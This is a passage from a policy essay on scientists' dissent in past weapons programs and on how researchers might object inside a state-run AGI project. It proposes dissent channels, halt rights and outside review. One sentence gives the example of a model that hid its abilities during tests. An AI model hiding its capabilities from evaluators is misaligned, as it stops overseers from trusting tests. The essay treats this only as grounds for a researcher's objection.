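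The seven cases included only under the loose reading have strong rival explanations. For example, the Soviet Union collapsed between Pasechnik's defection and the Russian ban on germ weapons, and the Cuban Missile Crisis preceded the 1963 test ban.

The strict total could be even lower, because the scientists of 1946 were fighting a public bill in Congress, which is very different from objecting inside a secret program. If they are excluded, the only strict success is the Sandia campaign.

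Counting dissenters instead of decisions makes little difference. Sakharov accounts for six cases, and Meselson and JASON for two each. If each is counted once, by best result, the strict total is 2 out of 25 and the loose total is 11 out of 25.

### Why nobody can calculate the true rate

The table probably misses many small successes, especially on safety. If officials accept a warning at once, there is no dispute, and there may be no record for historians to find. Records can also stay secret for decades. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the request that made JASON's Vietnam study public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

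The record probably misses even more failures. Rotblat had to live long enough and become well known before he could explain why he had left Los Alamos. A junior chemist whose supervisor threw away a memorandum would have left no trace. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found less about arms control in Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994).

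Even moderate guesses about the missing cases change the success rate substantially. The middle reading has 7 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 22 percent. If three more failures went unrecorded for each known one, the rate would fall to about 7 percent. If 25 quiet successes went unrecorded instead, it would rise to 56 percent. The evidence doesn't show which guess is closer to the truth.

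Famous programs are also overrepresented. Seven of the 32 cases come from the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, when the war and an almost finished weapon made it unusually hard for dissent to succeed. Only four cases concern biological or chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia account for 29 of the 32 cases, and none come from China's weapons programs, for example.

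Participants have reasons to exaggerate their influence, particularly when defending their work for the military. When protesters disrupted lectures by JASON physicists in Europe in 1972, the physicists answered that their advice had prevented the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Ienna and Turchetti (2023), in *JASON in Europe*, report that the protesters called this influence illusory. Officials can have the opposite bias, since a leader who changes course may prefer to say it was his own idea.

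### What did the successes have in common?

The seven successes in the middle reading can be compared with the other 25 cases, though the numbers are too small for statistics.

The clearest difference is support from a second authority with power of its own. Members of Congress took up the objection in four cases: the 1946 Act, the Sandia campaign, Woodruff's complaint and Kidder's report. Three of these, including both strict successes, led to a change, compared with four of the other 28 cases. But legislators may choose causes already likely to win, which would make their help look more effective than it is. They can also oppose the dissenters, as Senator McMahon did when he pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

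Objections also succeeded more often when they relied mainly on technical claims that other experts could check. Eight did so: Gavrilov's, Sakharov's in 1958 and 1962, both of JASON's, and those of Woodruff, Kidder and the Sandia engineers. Four of the eight succeeded, compared with three of the other 24. Sakharov's failure over the duplicate test shows the limit of this advantage, because nobody independent of the program could check his claim and act on it.

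Many dissenters failed despite having an ally in office, so such allies helped less than one might expect. The advisers of 1949 had Lilienthal's support, and Kurchatov's group had its minister's in 1954. Senators Vandenberg and Glenn were more useful allies because they did not work for the President. Vandenberg could delay a bill himself, and Glenn could take the engineers' warning to a cabinet secretary without asking their managers.

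Having more time before a decision did not guarantee success. Bohr began more than a year before Hiroshima and failed, while Nixon renounced toxin weapons 25 days after Meselson wrote his paper. The Sandia engineers, however, benefited from having years to find a new audience.

Being hard to replace made little difference. Sakharov was among the most valuable weapons designers in the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev listened to him, but rarely agreed. His one medium-confidence success came when he controlled the work himself. Rotblat, Kapitsa and Bethe all withheld their labor without changing a decision.

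What the scientists asked for could explain much of this pattern. In all seven successes, they asked for something the government could grant without giving up a capability it badly wanted. Members of Congress and outside experts may be more willing to support such requests. With only seven successes, nobody can separate the effect of a modest request from the effect of a powerful supporter.

### Where historians disagree with this pattern

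The historian Sarah Bridger also finds that scientists won limited concessions more easily than large ones. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) concludes that the Manhattan Project's politically active scientists had some success only with civilian control of atomic energy, and failed to prevent the use of the bomb. Hymans (2016), in a review of her later book, *Scientists at War*, describes a broader pattern in which governments accepted course corrections from scientists who broadly supported the Cold War, and listened less as the scientists' disagreement became more fundamental.

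Bridger's view of the early 1960s is more optimistic than the one in the table. She credits Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, with a key role in the 1963 test ban, and Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and later became Nixon's science adviser, with helping to win the Nixon administration's support for the Geneva Protocol. Neither case clearly counts as dissent, since Kennedy wanted a test ban and Nixon was open to persuasion. But the cases suggest that scientists who worked patiently with a sympathetic president achieved things that a count of objections leaves out.

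Bridger is more pessimistic about later decades, arguing that scientists' influence was fading under Nixon and had almost gone by the 1980s. Yet three of the seven successes on the middle reading came between 1990 and 1995. The end of the Cold War probably explains part of the difference, because it made concessions easier. Bridger also studied mainly elite academic scientists, whereas Kidder and the Sandia engineers worked inside the weapons laboratories. JASON's success in 1995 is harder to reconcile with her account, since its members included the kind of scientists she wrote about.

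Bridger also suggests that replaceability matters more than the individual cases imply. She argues that elite scientists lost political power partly because the government could increasingly get its research from private firms and less prestigious universities. Hymans objects that she did not study the scientists at those places, who may have had the same ethical concerns, and that elite universities still trained many of the professors at less prestigious ones. If Bridger is right, governments gradually became less dependent on elite scientists as a group, a change that studying individual resignations would not reveal.

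Her work also suggests that dissent can fail and leave later scientists with less access, a result the four outcomes don't cover. After several of Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner, he dismantled the White House advisory system they belonged to.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista disagrees more sharply with this pattern. He argues that networks of scientists, physicians and other citizens from both sides of the Cold War influenced Soviet policy on arms control, although many observers consider their influence negligible. A review in *Physics Today* finds the argument powerful and notes the book's detailed account of how Khrushchev came to accept the test ban. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature, so its scientists could not get the kind of help that Congress gave the Sandia engineers. If Evangelista is right, foreign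 colleagues partly made up for this because they could speak openly to Soviet officials and show them that influential Americans also wanted limits. This would help explain why the Soviet government changed its mind about missile defense a few years after rejecting Sakharov's letter.

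## Would researchers in a state-run AGI project have more or less influence?

Researchers in a state-run AGI project would probably have less influence than AI company employees have now, because security rules would stop them from speaking publicly and might stop them from joining a rival. They could still have more influence than the Chicago scientists had in 1945, at least while the work depends on people. No such project is publicly known to exist, so the evidence comes from what planners have proposed for one, how the US government treated AI companies in 2026, and what staff protests at those companies achieved.

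### What the planners expect

The best-known forecast of a state-run AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work under contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than the military employing the researchers directly. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave".

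Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study of how a state-run AGI project could work. They treated researchers largely as a security risk, writing that a large fraction of those at leading American labs are Chinese nationals and that Chinese intelligence also uses people with family or financial ties to China, including American citizens. They also wanted a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked.

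The government might not need to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defense contracts. If the government took most of the computing power, it could in effect ban anyone else from training the most advanced models.

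Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed nationalization.

### How far the government had gone by late 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to back down. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth threatened either to cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to military needs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*,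 found the law ambiguous on whether the government could force such a change. Anthropic still refused. The Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

On June 2 President Donald Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the license requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it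 switched off both models for everyone.

Officials were worried about a reported way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. More than 30 people from industry and universities wrote to the administration asking it to release the model (Kelley, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). He withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* attributes this to a joint security review by Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and no public evidence shows that the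 letter changed his mind.

The government's safety work also became more secret. In June officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August 3 the White House had finished the rules for its voluntary reviews, but it did not publish them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the method for testing a model's hacking ability and the threshold that decides which models the rules cover are both classified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies attended a White House meeting on August 4, and Fortune (2026) reported that those present accepted the arrangement. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free*, described the government and the companies working on secret safety measures while lawmakers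 attacked an "ad-hoc" strategy. The White House still had not published the rules on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In September the White House asked to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By November officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing center to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News (2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*).

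All this falls well short of a nationalized AGI project. Private companies still owned the models and employed the researchers. The government's own large program, the Genesis Mission, had a different aim. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes it as 278 projects that use AI to speed up science. But the June order let the government cut off foreign researchers' access to their own company's models in one evening, without the kind of hearing Oppenheimer got.

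### The comparison with 1945

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The comparison is imperfect because the Army controlled the bomb project before there was a bomb, while private companies already sell AI to the public. This difference affects several of the five points below.

| | Scientists in 1945 | AI company researchers in late 2026 | A state-run project, as forecast |
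|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Thousands of staff, with the work almost finished | AI writes most of the code, but people still direct it | A few hundred researchers and more capable AI |
| Outside knowledge | Almost none | Wide public use and many outside experts | Older models public, the newest secret |
| Other employers | No other American bomb project | Several competing companies | Few or none |
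| Speed | Eight weeks from the Franck Report to Hiroshima | Months between major models | Some decisions within weeks or days |
| Need for the makers afterwards | Little, once the Army had a bomb | The company runs and updates the model | The state runs the model but may need help to change it |

The clearest advantage researchers have over their counterparts in 1945 is that outside experts know enough to check claims. When the government said Fable was dangerous, Anthropic said a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing, and other experts could check. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have checked a claim about the bomb. This advantage would shrink in a secret AGI project, because outsiders would understand the general argument but would have tested only older models. Even under the voluntary rules of 2026, an outside scientist who thinks a model is too dangerous to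 release cannot find out whether it crosses the government's threshold.

An OpenAI researcher who objects to a military contract can now apply to a company that refused one. That option would mostly disappear if the companies merged or the government took the computing power. Foreign researchers would be in the weakest position, since they would need the state's permission to work at all. Still, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos rule after only two weeks, which suggests that the government, or at least the company, did not want to go long without them.

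Aschenbrenner gave an example of how fast a project might have to decide. In it, safety measurements on a new model look ambiguous, and some staff want to delay the next training run by three months. Then an intelligence report comes in that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. The researchers would understand the measurements but might never see the report, so officials could overrule them using facts they could not check, as in 1945. Researchers would also have no time for a campaign like the Sandia engineers', which lasted more than fifteen years. But the Chicago scientists had only one decision to influence before Hiroshima, while an AI project trains one model after another. Researchers who lose an argument over one model might win it over a later one, if the first behaves badly enough to support them and does no irreparable harm.

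A state needs a model's makers less once the model is finished, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run on any suitable computers. During the February dispute, officials told Michigan Public (2026) that the Pentagon planned to keep using Anthropic's tools whatever the company wanted. But Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic adapt the model implies that the Pentagon needed the company's help to change it. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* connects this problem with tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never fully written down. A state could seize the weights in a day, but it would have to persuade or force people to share what they know.

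### How much does the work still need people?

Past programs continued after even very good scientists resigned, and AI could make it easier to carry on without them. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025, and they expected that share to reach three quarters by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

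But researchers also choose which ideas to test, judge whether the results can be trusted and invent new methods, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how many researchers a lab needs. A colleague who has no objections could often take over routine supervision, but someone unusually good at inventing methods would be harder to replace.

That advantage may not last. In 2025, Harris and Harris expected that AI would soon do most or all AI research, with millions of agents working at computer speed. If they are right, even the most inventive researchers will become replaceable.

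Automation could increase researchers' influence for a while before removing it. Suppose AI lets each researcher supervise twice as much work as before, and then half the researchers walk out. The project continues at its old pace. An official satisfied with that pace can ignore the walkout, but one racing China will notice that the full team would have been twice as fast, and may offer concessions to get people back. Once AI can do the research without supervision, neither official has any reason to negotiate.

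### What staff protests have changed

AI company employees have protested several times against military uses of their work. Most of these protests were aimed at changing an employer's decision and came from outside any secret program, so they do not belong among the 32 historical cases. Their results still give some idea of how much influence these employees have now.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyze drone targets. Google did not renew the contract, according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. The protest seems to have reversed the company's decision, but the Pentagon kept buying AI. The Next Web describes military AI as experimental in 2018 and industrial in scale by 2026.

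The next large protest came two days after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. They accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). About 200 people had signed the appeal by that evening. By March 10, nearly 900 had signed, and employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

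OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, accepting the broad "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. Within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed. Staff pressure probably contributed to the change, since Fortune (2026) thought some of Altman's public posts were meant to calm employees. But the company also faced public anger, including chalk graffiti outside its offices, and nobody can separate its effect from that of staff pressure.

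In April more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive to reject a deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal anyway. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto lawful government decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that in May, union members at Google DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of a bid to unionize, and that employees hoped to use the union to end military use of Google's AI.

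The July letter was different because many of the signers' bosses agreed with it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers and says both their companies endorsed the letter.

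| Date | What employees wanted | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google to leave Project Maven | Thousands | Google let the contract expire |
| February–March 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 900 | OpenAI signed, then added limits on surveillance |
| April 2026 | Google to refuse classified military work | More than 600 | Google signed |
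| July 2026 | The US government to help build ways to slow AI | 1,134 | No known government commitment by early December |

Employees had more success in 2018 than in 2026, perhaps partly because of competition between companies. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to Pentagon contracts similar to Google's. If Google had refused, the Pentagon could have used a rival's model, and Google would have risked the same treatment as Anthropic. The number of signers may also have mattered. The 600 signers were about 0.3 percent of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Google's parent company, though probably a larger share of its AI researchers.

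### More influence than now, or less?

The best argument that a state project would increase researchers' influence is that it would be small and have no domestic rival. Seventy people signed Szilard's final petition, and seventy would be more than a tenth of a team of a few hundred. Officials could not respond by hiring another American company. Without commercial rivals, managers would also have one less reason to reject a delay, although competition with China would remain.

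Researchers might also find it easier to reach officials. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to "crack down" on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Other insiders said executives had dismissed their researchers' warnings about security. A cleared researcher in a state project could legally give such a warning to an official. OpenAI has already tried a version of this. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), it wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and advise on the risks. Newser's *Altman* reports that it won the right to place employees inside the Pentagon to oversee safety. There is no public evidence yet of what they have achieved.

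Researchers would also shape the system through their daily work. Sakharov could reduce the fallout from the largest Soviet bomb because he was designing it. Someone who builds an AI model's safeguards could have similar influence over details, unless managers gave that work to someone else.

But access has often not given scientists influence. The advisers of 1949 had secret information and had been formally asked for their views, and Truman overruled them. When governments have given way to scientists, they have mostly given up things they could do without, and a government that had just nationalized AGI research would presumably want AGI very badly. It would be more likely to accept an extra safety test than a long delay.

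A state project would also take away the options employees had in 2026. They signed public letters under their own names, filed a court brief and spoke to reporters, and they could resign without losing their profession. A cleared researcher who spoke out in these ways might lose access to the work or face prosecution, and one who resigned could not explain why. Managers could also watch a team of a few hundred people much more closely than the Army watched the Manhattan Project's workforce.

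These losses seem larger than the gains, especially as automation advances. A safety objection could still succeed if it required only a modest change and reached an official who wanted to hear it. Objections to the project's purpose would probably do no better than they did in 1945.

Researchers would have the most influence before they joined. In 1943, physicists kept Los Alamos civilian because Groves still needed to recruit them. AI researchers could bargain over the terms of a state project in the same way, but only while the project could not succeed without them.

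## What would protect useful dissent in a state-run AGI project?

Researchers who still had bargaining power could ask for the right to object and get an answer. Few published plans for a state AGI project include such a right. If past cases are a guide, it would get more objections heard but would seldom change a decision that leaders badly wanted to make.

### What the published proposals provide

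*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, has the fullest provisions. She starts with reports that technical staff would have to make whether or not anyone was worried. These would be due at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. They would also be due each time "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, grew by a set multiple. For similar checks, OpenAI's safety framework used a twofold increase, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold increase. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for stopping work, so leaders would hear of a danger before they had to act on it.

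She would model an emergency system on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A researcher who disagreed with a decision would use a separate channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to have to resolve objections, whereas some government dissent channels only inform leaders of them. Her model is a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command, review the case. The objector could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers dissent channels. Because AI risks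 are hard to prove in advance, she suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. That person would have to justify the halt within the hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. A Board of technical experts with powers granted by Congress would make the final decision. The Board would also have to approve, by a supermajority, each new stage of a model's development.

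Harris and Harris also want whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. They want overseers to talk to researchers directly, because some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. But they want staff to hand over personal phones and laptops for review, and they want an executive order that would let companies dismiss people over background checks without being sued. A manager could use these powers against a researcher who had just reported a problem.

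Other proposals leave staff out. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for a project run by the United States and its allies. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, major decisions would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, and each founding government would hold a switch that could shut down the data centers. These rules protect governments from one another but don't protect a researcher who objects. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail as businesses. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to supervise them closely but don't explain how an employee could reach Congress.

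*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how to manage a centralized national project among its open questions. Even rules for private companies can be vague about dissent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework bases its whistleblower provisions on "severe risk" without defining the term. An employee would have to guess whether the law covered a particular warning.

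### Six provisions and six past cases

Past cases suggest six provisions, and Hastings-Woodhouse includes something close to most of them.

| Provision | Past case | Nearest equivalent in her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Objections reach the decision-maker by a deadline | Szilard petition, 1945 | Emergency line to the President, but no deadline for ordinary dissent |
| Written minority opinions | General Advisory Committee's annexes, 1949 | None |
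| No loss of clearance over advice | Oppenheimer, 1954 | Whistleblower protection, with no rule on clearances |
| Cleared reviewers outside the project | Drell panel, 1990 | Board that could include independent experts |
| Access to a second authority | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Inspector general whose findings go to Congress |
| Scheduled review of the founding premise | German bomb threat, 1944 | Separate unit to track rivals' progress |

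A deadline for delivering petitions to the head of government could help protect dissent. With a limit of three days, about as long as a courier needed to reach Potsdam, Truman would have had the petition by July 22, 1945, three days before the Army signed the strike order. He would probably still have bombed Hiroshima, but he might have insisted on approving each later bomb. The rule would also have needed to require delivery of the signers' own words, since Nichols wanted to add comments, and a written reply. Officials drafting that reply would have had to describe the target, which might have exposed Truman's apparent belief that it was a military base.

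**Written minority opinions.** Members of the General Advisory Committee could already write minority opinions in 1949, and Truman still overruled them. A rule requiring the committee's report to include every member's view could still have helped. The report left out Seaborg's letter, which leaned toward making the hydrogen bomb. Including it would have given Truman a fuller picture and kept Oppenheimer's opponents from accusing him in 1954 of hiding it. The rule might have mattered more in June 1945, when the Scientific Panel gave Stimson a single recommendation and did not mention the Franck Report's argument for delay. But opponents can quote a written dissent, as the AEC's lawyer did when he read Oppenheimer's annex back to him.

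**A rule against revoking clearances over advice** would have forced Nichols to drop the hydrogen bomb allegations and stopped the hearing board from counting Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm against him. He would probably have lost his clearance anyway, because he had lied to security officers. A tougher rule could require an agency that reopened an old file soon after a dispute over advice to show that it would have treated a supporter of its policy the same way. Strauss would have found that difficult, though he could have pointed to the stricter rules of 1953. No rule about clearances would have made Truman reappoint Oppenheimer to the committee in 1952. An AGI project would have plenty of old files to reopen if, like Harris and Harris, it treated relatives or money in China as a security risk.

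**Outside reviewers with security clearances could help protect useful dissent.** The Drell panel confirmed the Sandia engineers' case six months after Cheney had taken the SRAM-A missiles off alert, when the engineers had already largely won. A similar panel in 1974 could have examined the older circuits and might have saved years. It would have needed the power to start its own inquiry and to report outside the Pentagon, because officials there had responded to the engineers' warnings with studies.

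The engineers could show visitors burned weapon parts. AI risks are harder to demonstrate, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that forecasting AI catastrophes has no well-established methods, so two panels could examine the same model and disagree. Qualified reviewers would also be scarce, because the project might have absorbed most of the companies' staff. She suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Even a good panel could judge only technical claims, so it would be little help to someone who thought the project itself was wrong.

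**A second authority.** In 1946, scientists could go to Congress because Congress was making the decision, and they could enlist voters through groups such as the League of Women Voters. A researcher in a secret AGI project might get permission to brief a congressional committee, but could not seek public support. In June 1945, a right to approach the few members of Congress who knew about the bomb would probably have gotten Franck only a reply, since those members had secretly funded the weapon and the country was at war. In 1949, McMahon, the chairman of the congressional committee that knew the secrets, was pressing for the hydrogen bomb.

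AI could weaken this protection further. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how governments use AI. It also warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody may be left to refuse an unlawful order. An allied project might have an advantage because researchers who failed to persuade Washington could try London or Tokyo, whose governments would hold shutdown switches, but the draft treaty gives researchers no right to approach those governments.

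### Was there really a race?

The sixth provision, a scheduled review of the project's founding premise, is meant to catch the mistake of rushing to build a weapon against a rival who is not racing. In 2022 the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield argued that scientists and officials in the United States had made this mistake twice.

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists such as Szilard feared a German bomb. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale program, partly because a bomb would take three or four years, too late for the war. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, worked intensely on how to survive this "missile gap". In 1961 the new estimate was four Soviet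 missiles, compared with about forty American ones.

Belfield thinks fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, and worries that a mistaken fear of China could do the same for AGI. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, which kept it from many people whose plans assumed a missile gap.

One reply is that the scientists could not have known whether Germany had a bomb program. Germans had discovered fission, Germany had excellent physicists, and wrongly assuming that it had no program could have been disastrous. Belfield largely accepts this and says the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. Officials have also underestimated rivals, as Groves did when he predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb.

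This is a good defense of starting the Manhattan Project, but a weaker defense of how it continued. By late 1944 Rotblat knew that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and some of his colleagues evidently knew too, since he asked them why they were staying. A scheduled review would only have required officials to ask again on a fixed date whether Germany was still working on a bomb and tell the staff the answer, not to predict German decisions in 1942.

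At Los Alamos in December 1944, such a review would probably have let Rotblat give his real reason for leaving. A few others might have followed him, and more might have started asking what the bomb was now for, six months before the Franck Report. The review would almost certainly not have stopped the project, because the United States was still fighting Japan and, by Rotblat's account, Groves already had the Soviet Union in mind. A useful review would therefore have to make any new purpose explicit, so that people who had joined for the old one could decide again whether to take part.

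A review should also include at least one agency that gains nothing from a race. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who track China's progress from the people building AGI, so that the trackers have no reason to exaggerate that progress. But she suggests putting the trackers in the Defense Department, which might have its own reasons to exaggerate. In the 1950s the Air Force made some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy disagreed.

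The review might also find that the race was real. Harris and Harris think China is already competing seriously, and they expect it to notice a large American project and speed up its own. A review held a year after the start could find a race that the American project had helped cause. By then, stopping alone might look more dangerous than it did at first.

### Leaks, delay and unelected experts

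Protecting dissent means letting more people learn secrets. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Each extra person who reviews an objection is therefore a real risk. But researchers can often object without revealing such insights. For example, they can report that a model hid its abilities during tests without describing how the project trained it.

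Blocking an objection can also lead someone to leak it. Woodruff and Peurifoy both tried the official channel before their disputes reached the newspapers. Neither case proves that a better channel would have kept them private.

The objection about delay is harder to answer. Checks take time, and a project might be only weeks ahead of China. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that following her rules would effectively delay AGI until the science of testing and controlling models improves. She thinks the project should accept that, but someone who believes China is close behind will disagree. Her time limits are a better answer, because a junior researcher's halt would last an hour at most unless someone senior extended it. They would also limit the damage a saboteur could do. She offers a weaker version for a project that finds even this too risky, in which staff could only request a pause and reviewers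 would have to decide quickly. The six provisions would delay work less than either version, since none of them requires work to stop while leaders consider an objection.

Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would let a panel of scientists stop the government from training a model. A serious objection is that voters can remove a president but not the panel. She would limit the Board to technical safety and base its appointments on those of existing nuclear safety bodies, whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. But she concedes that no clear line separates safety from strategy. A Board that refused to approve a model during a crisis with China would be making a strategic decision, even if it called the decision technical.

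The six provisions are easier to defend because they give objectors a hearing and leave the decision with the same people as before. They can even strengthen elected leaders. In 1945, two unelected officials, a general and an assistant to the Secretary of War, kept the petition from the President.

### What a researcher could settle before joining

A researcher who cannot get any of these rules adopted could still negotiate the terms of leaving. Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Ackerman 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). Rotblat, by contrast, had to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. A recruit to a secret project could ask officials to approve in advance a short public statement saying only that the recruit had left over a disagreement about safety. The recruit should also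 ask which employers would be off limits afterward and, if foreign, what would happen to their visa.

The government might refuse to offer researchers good terms. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers would accept a remote site and close surveillance because they see the work as a calling and don't want to be left behind. A recruiter who expects this has little reason to offer good terms to one person. Several recruits would have a better chance if they asked for the same terms together, as the Los Alamos physicists did in 1943.

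Scientists can write down their conditions for leaving without anyone's permission. A dated note, with a copy left with a trusted friend before any secret work begins, would make it harder to keep putting off deciding whether to leave, as Rotblat's colleagues did. The conditions should name events, such as the project dropping a safety test it had promised, because a condition like "if it becomes too dangerous" is easy to reinterpret under pressure.

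They should also be events the researcher will be able to see. Someone who joins only to stay ahead of China could keep working for years after that reason had disappeared, because the intelligence showing this might be in a compartment they could not enter. Before signing, that person should ask for a written promise to be told the result of any review of China's progress, and decide what to do if the promise is broken.
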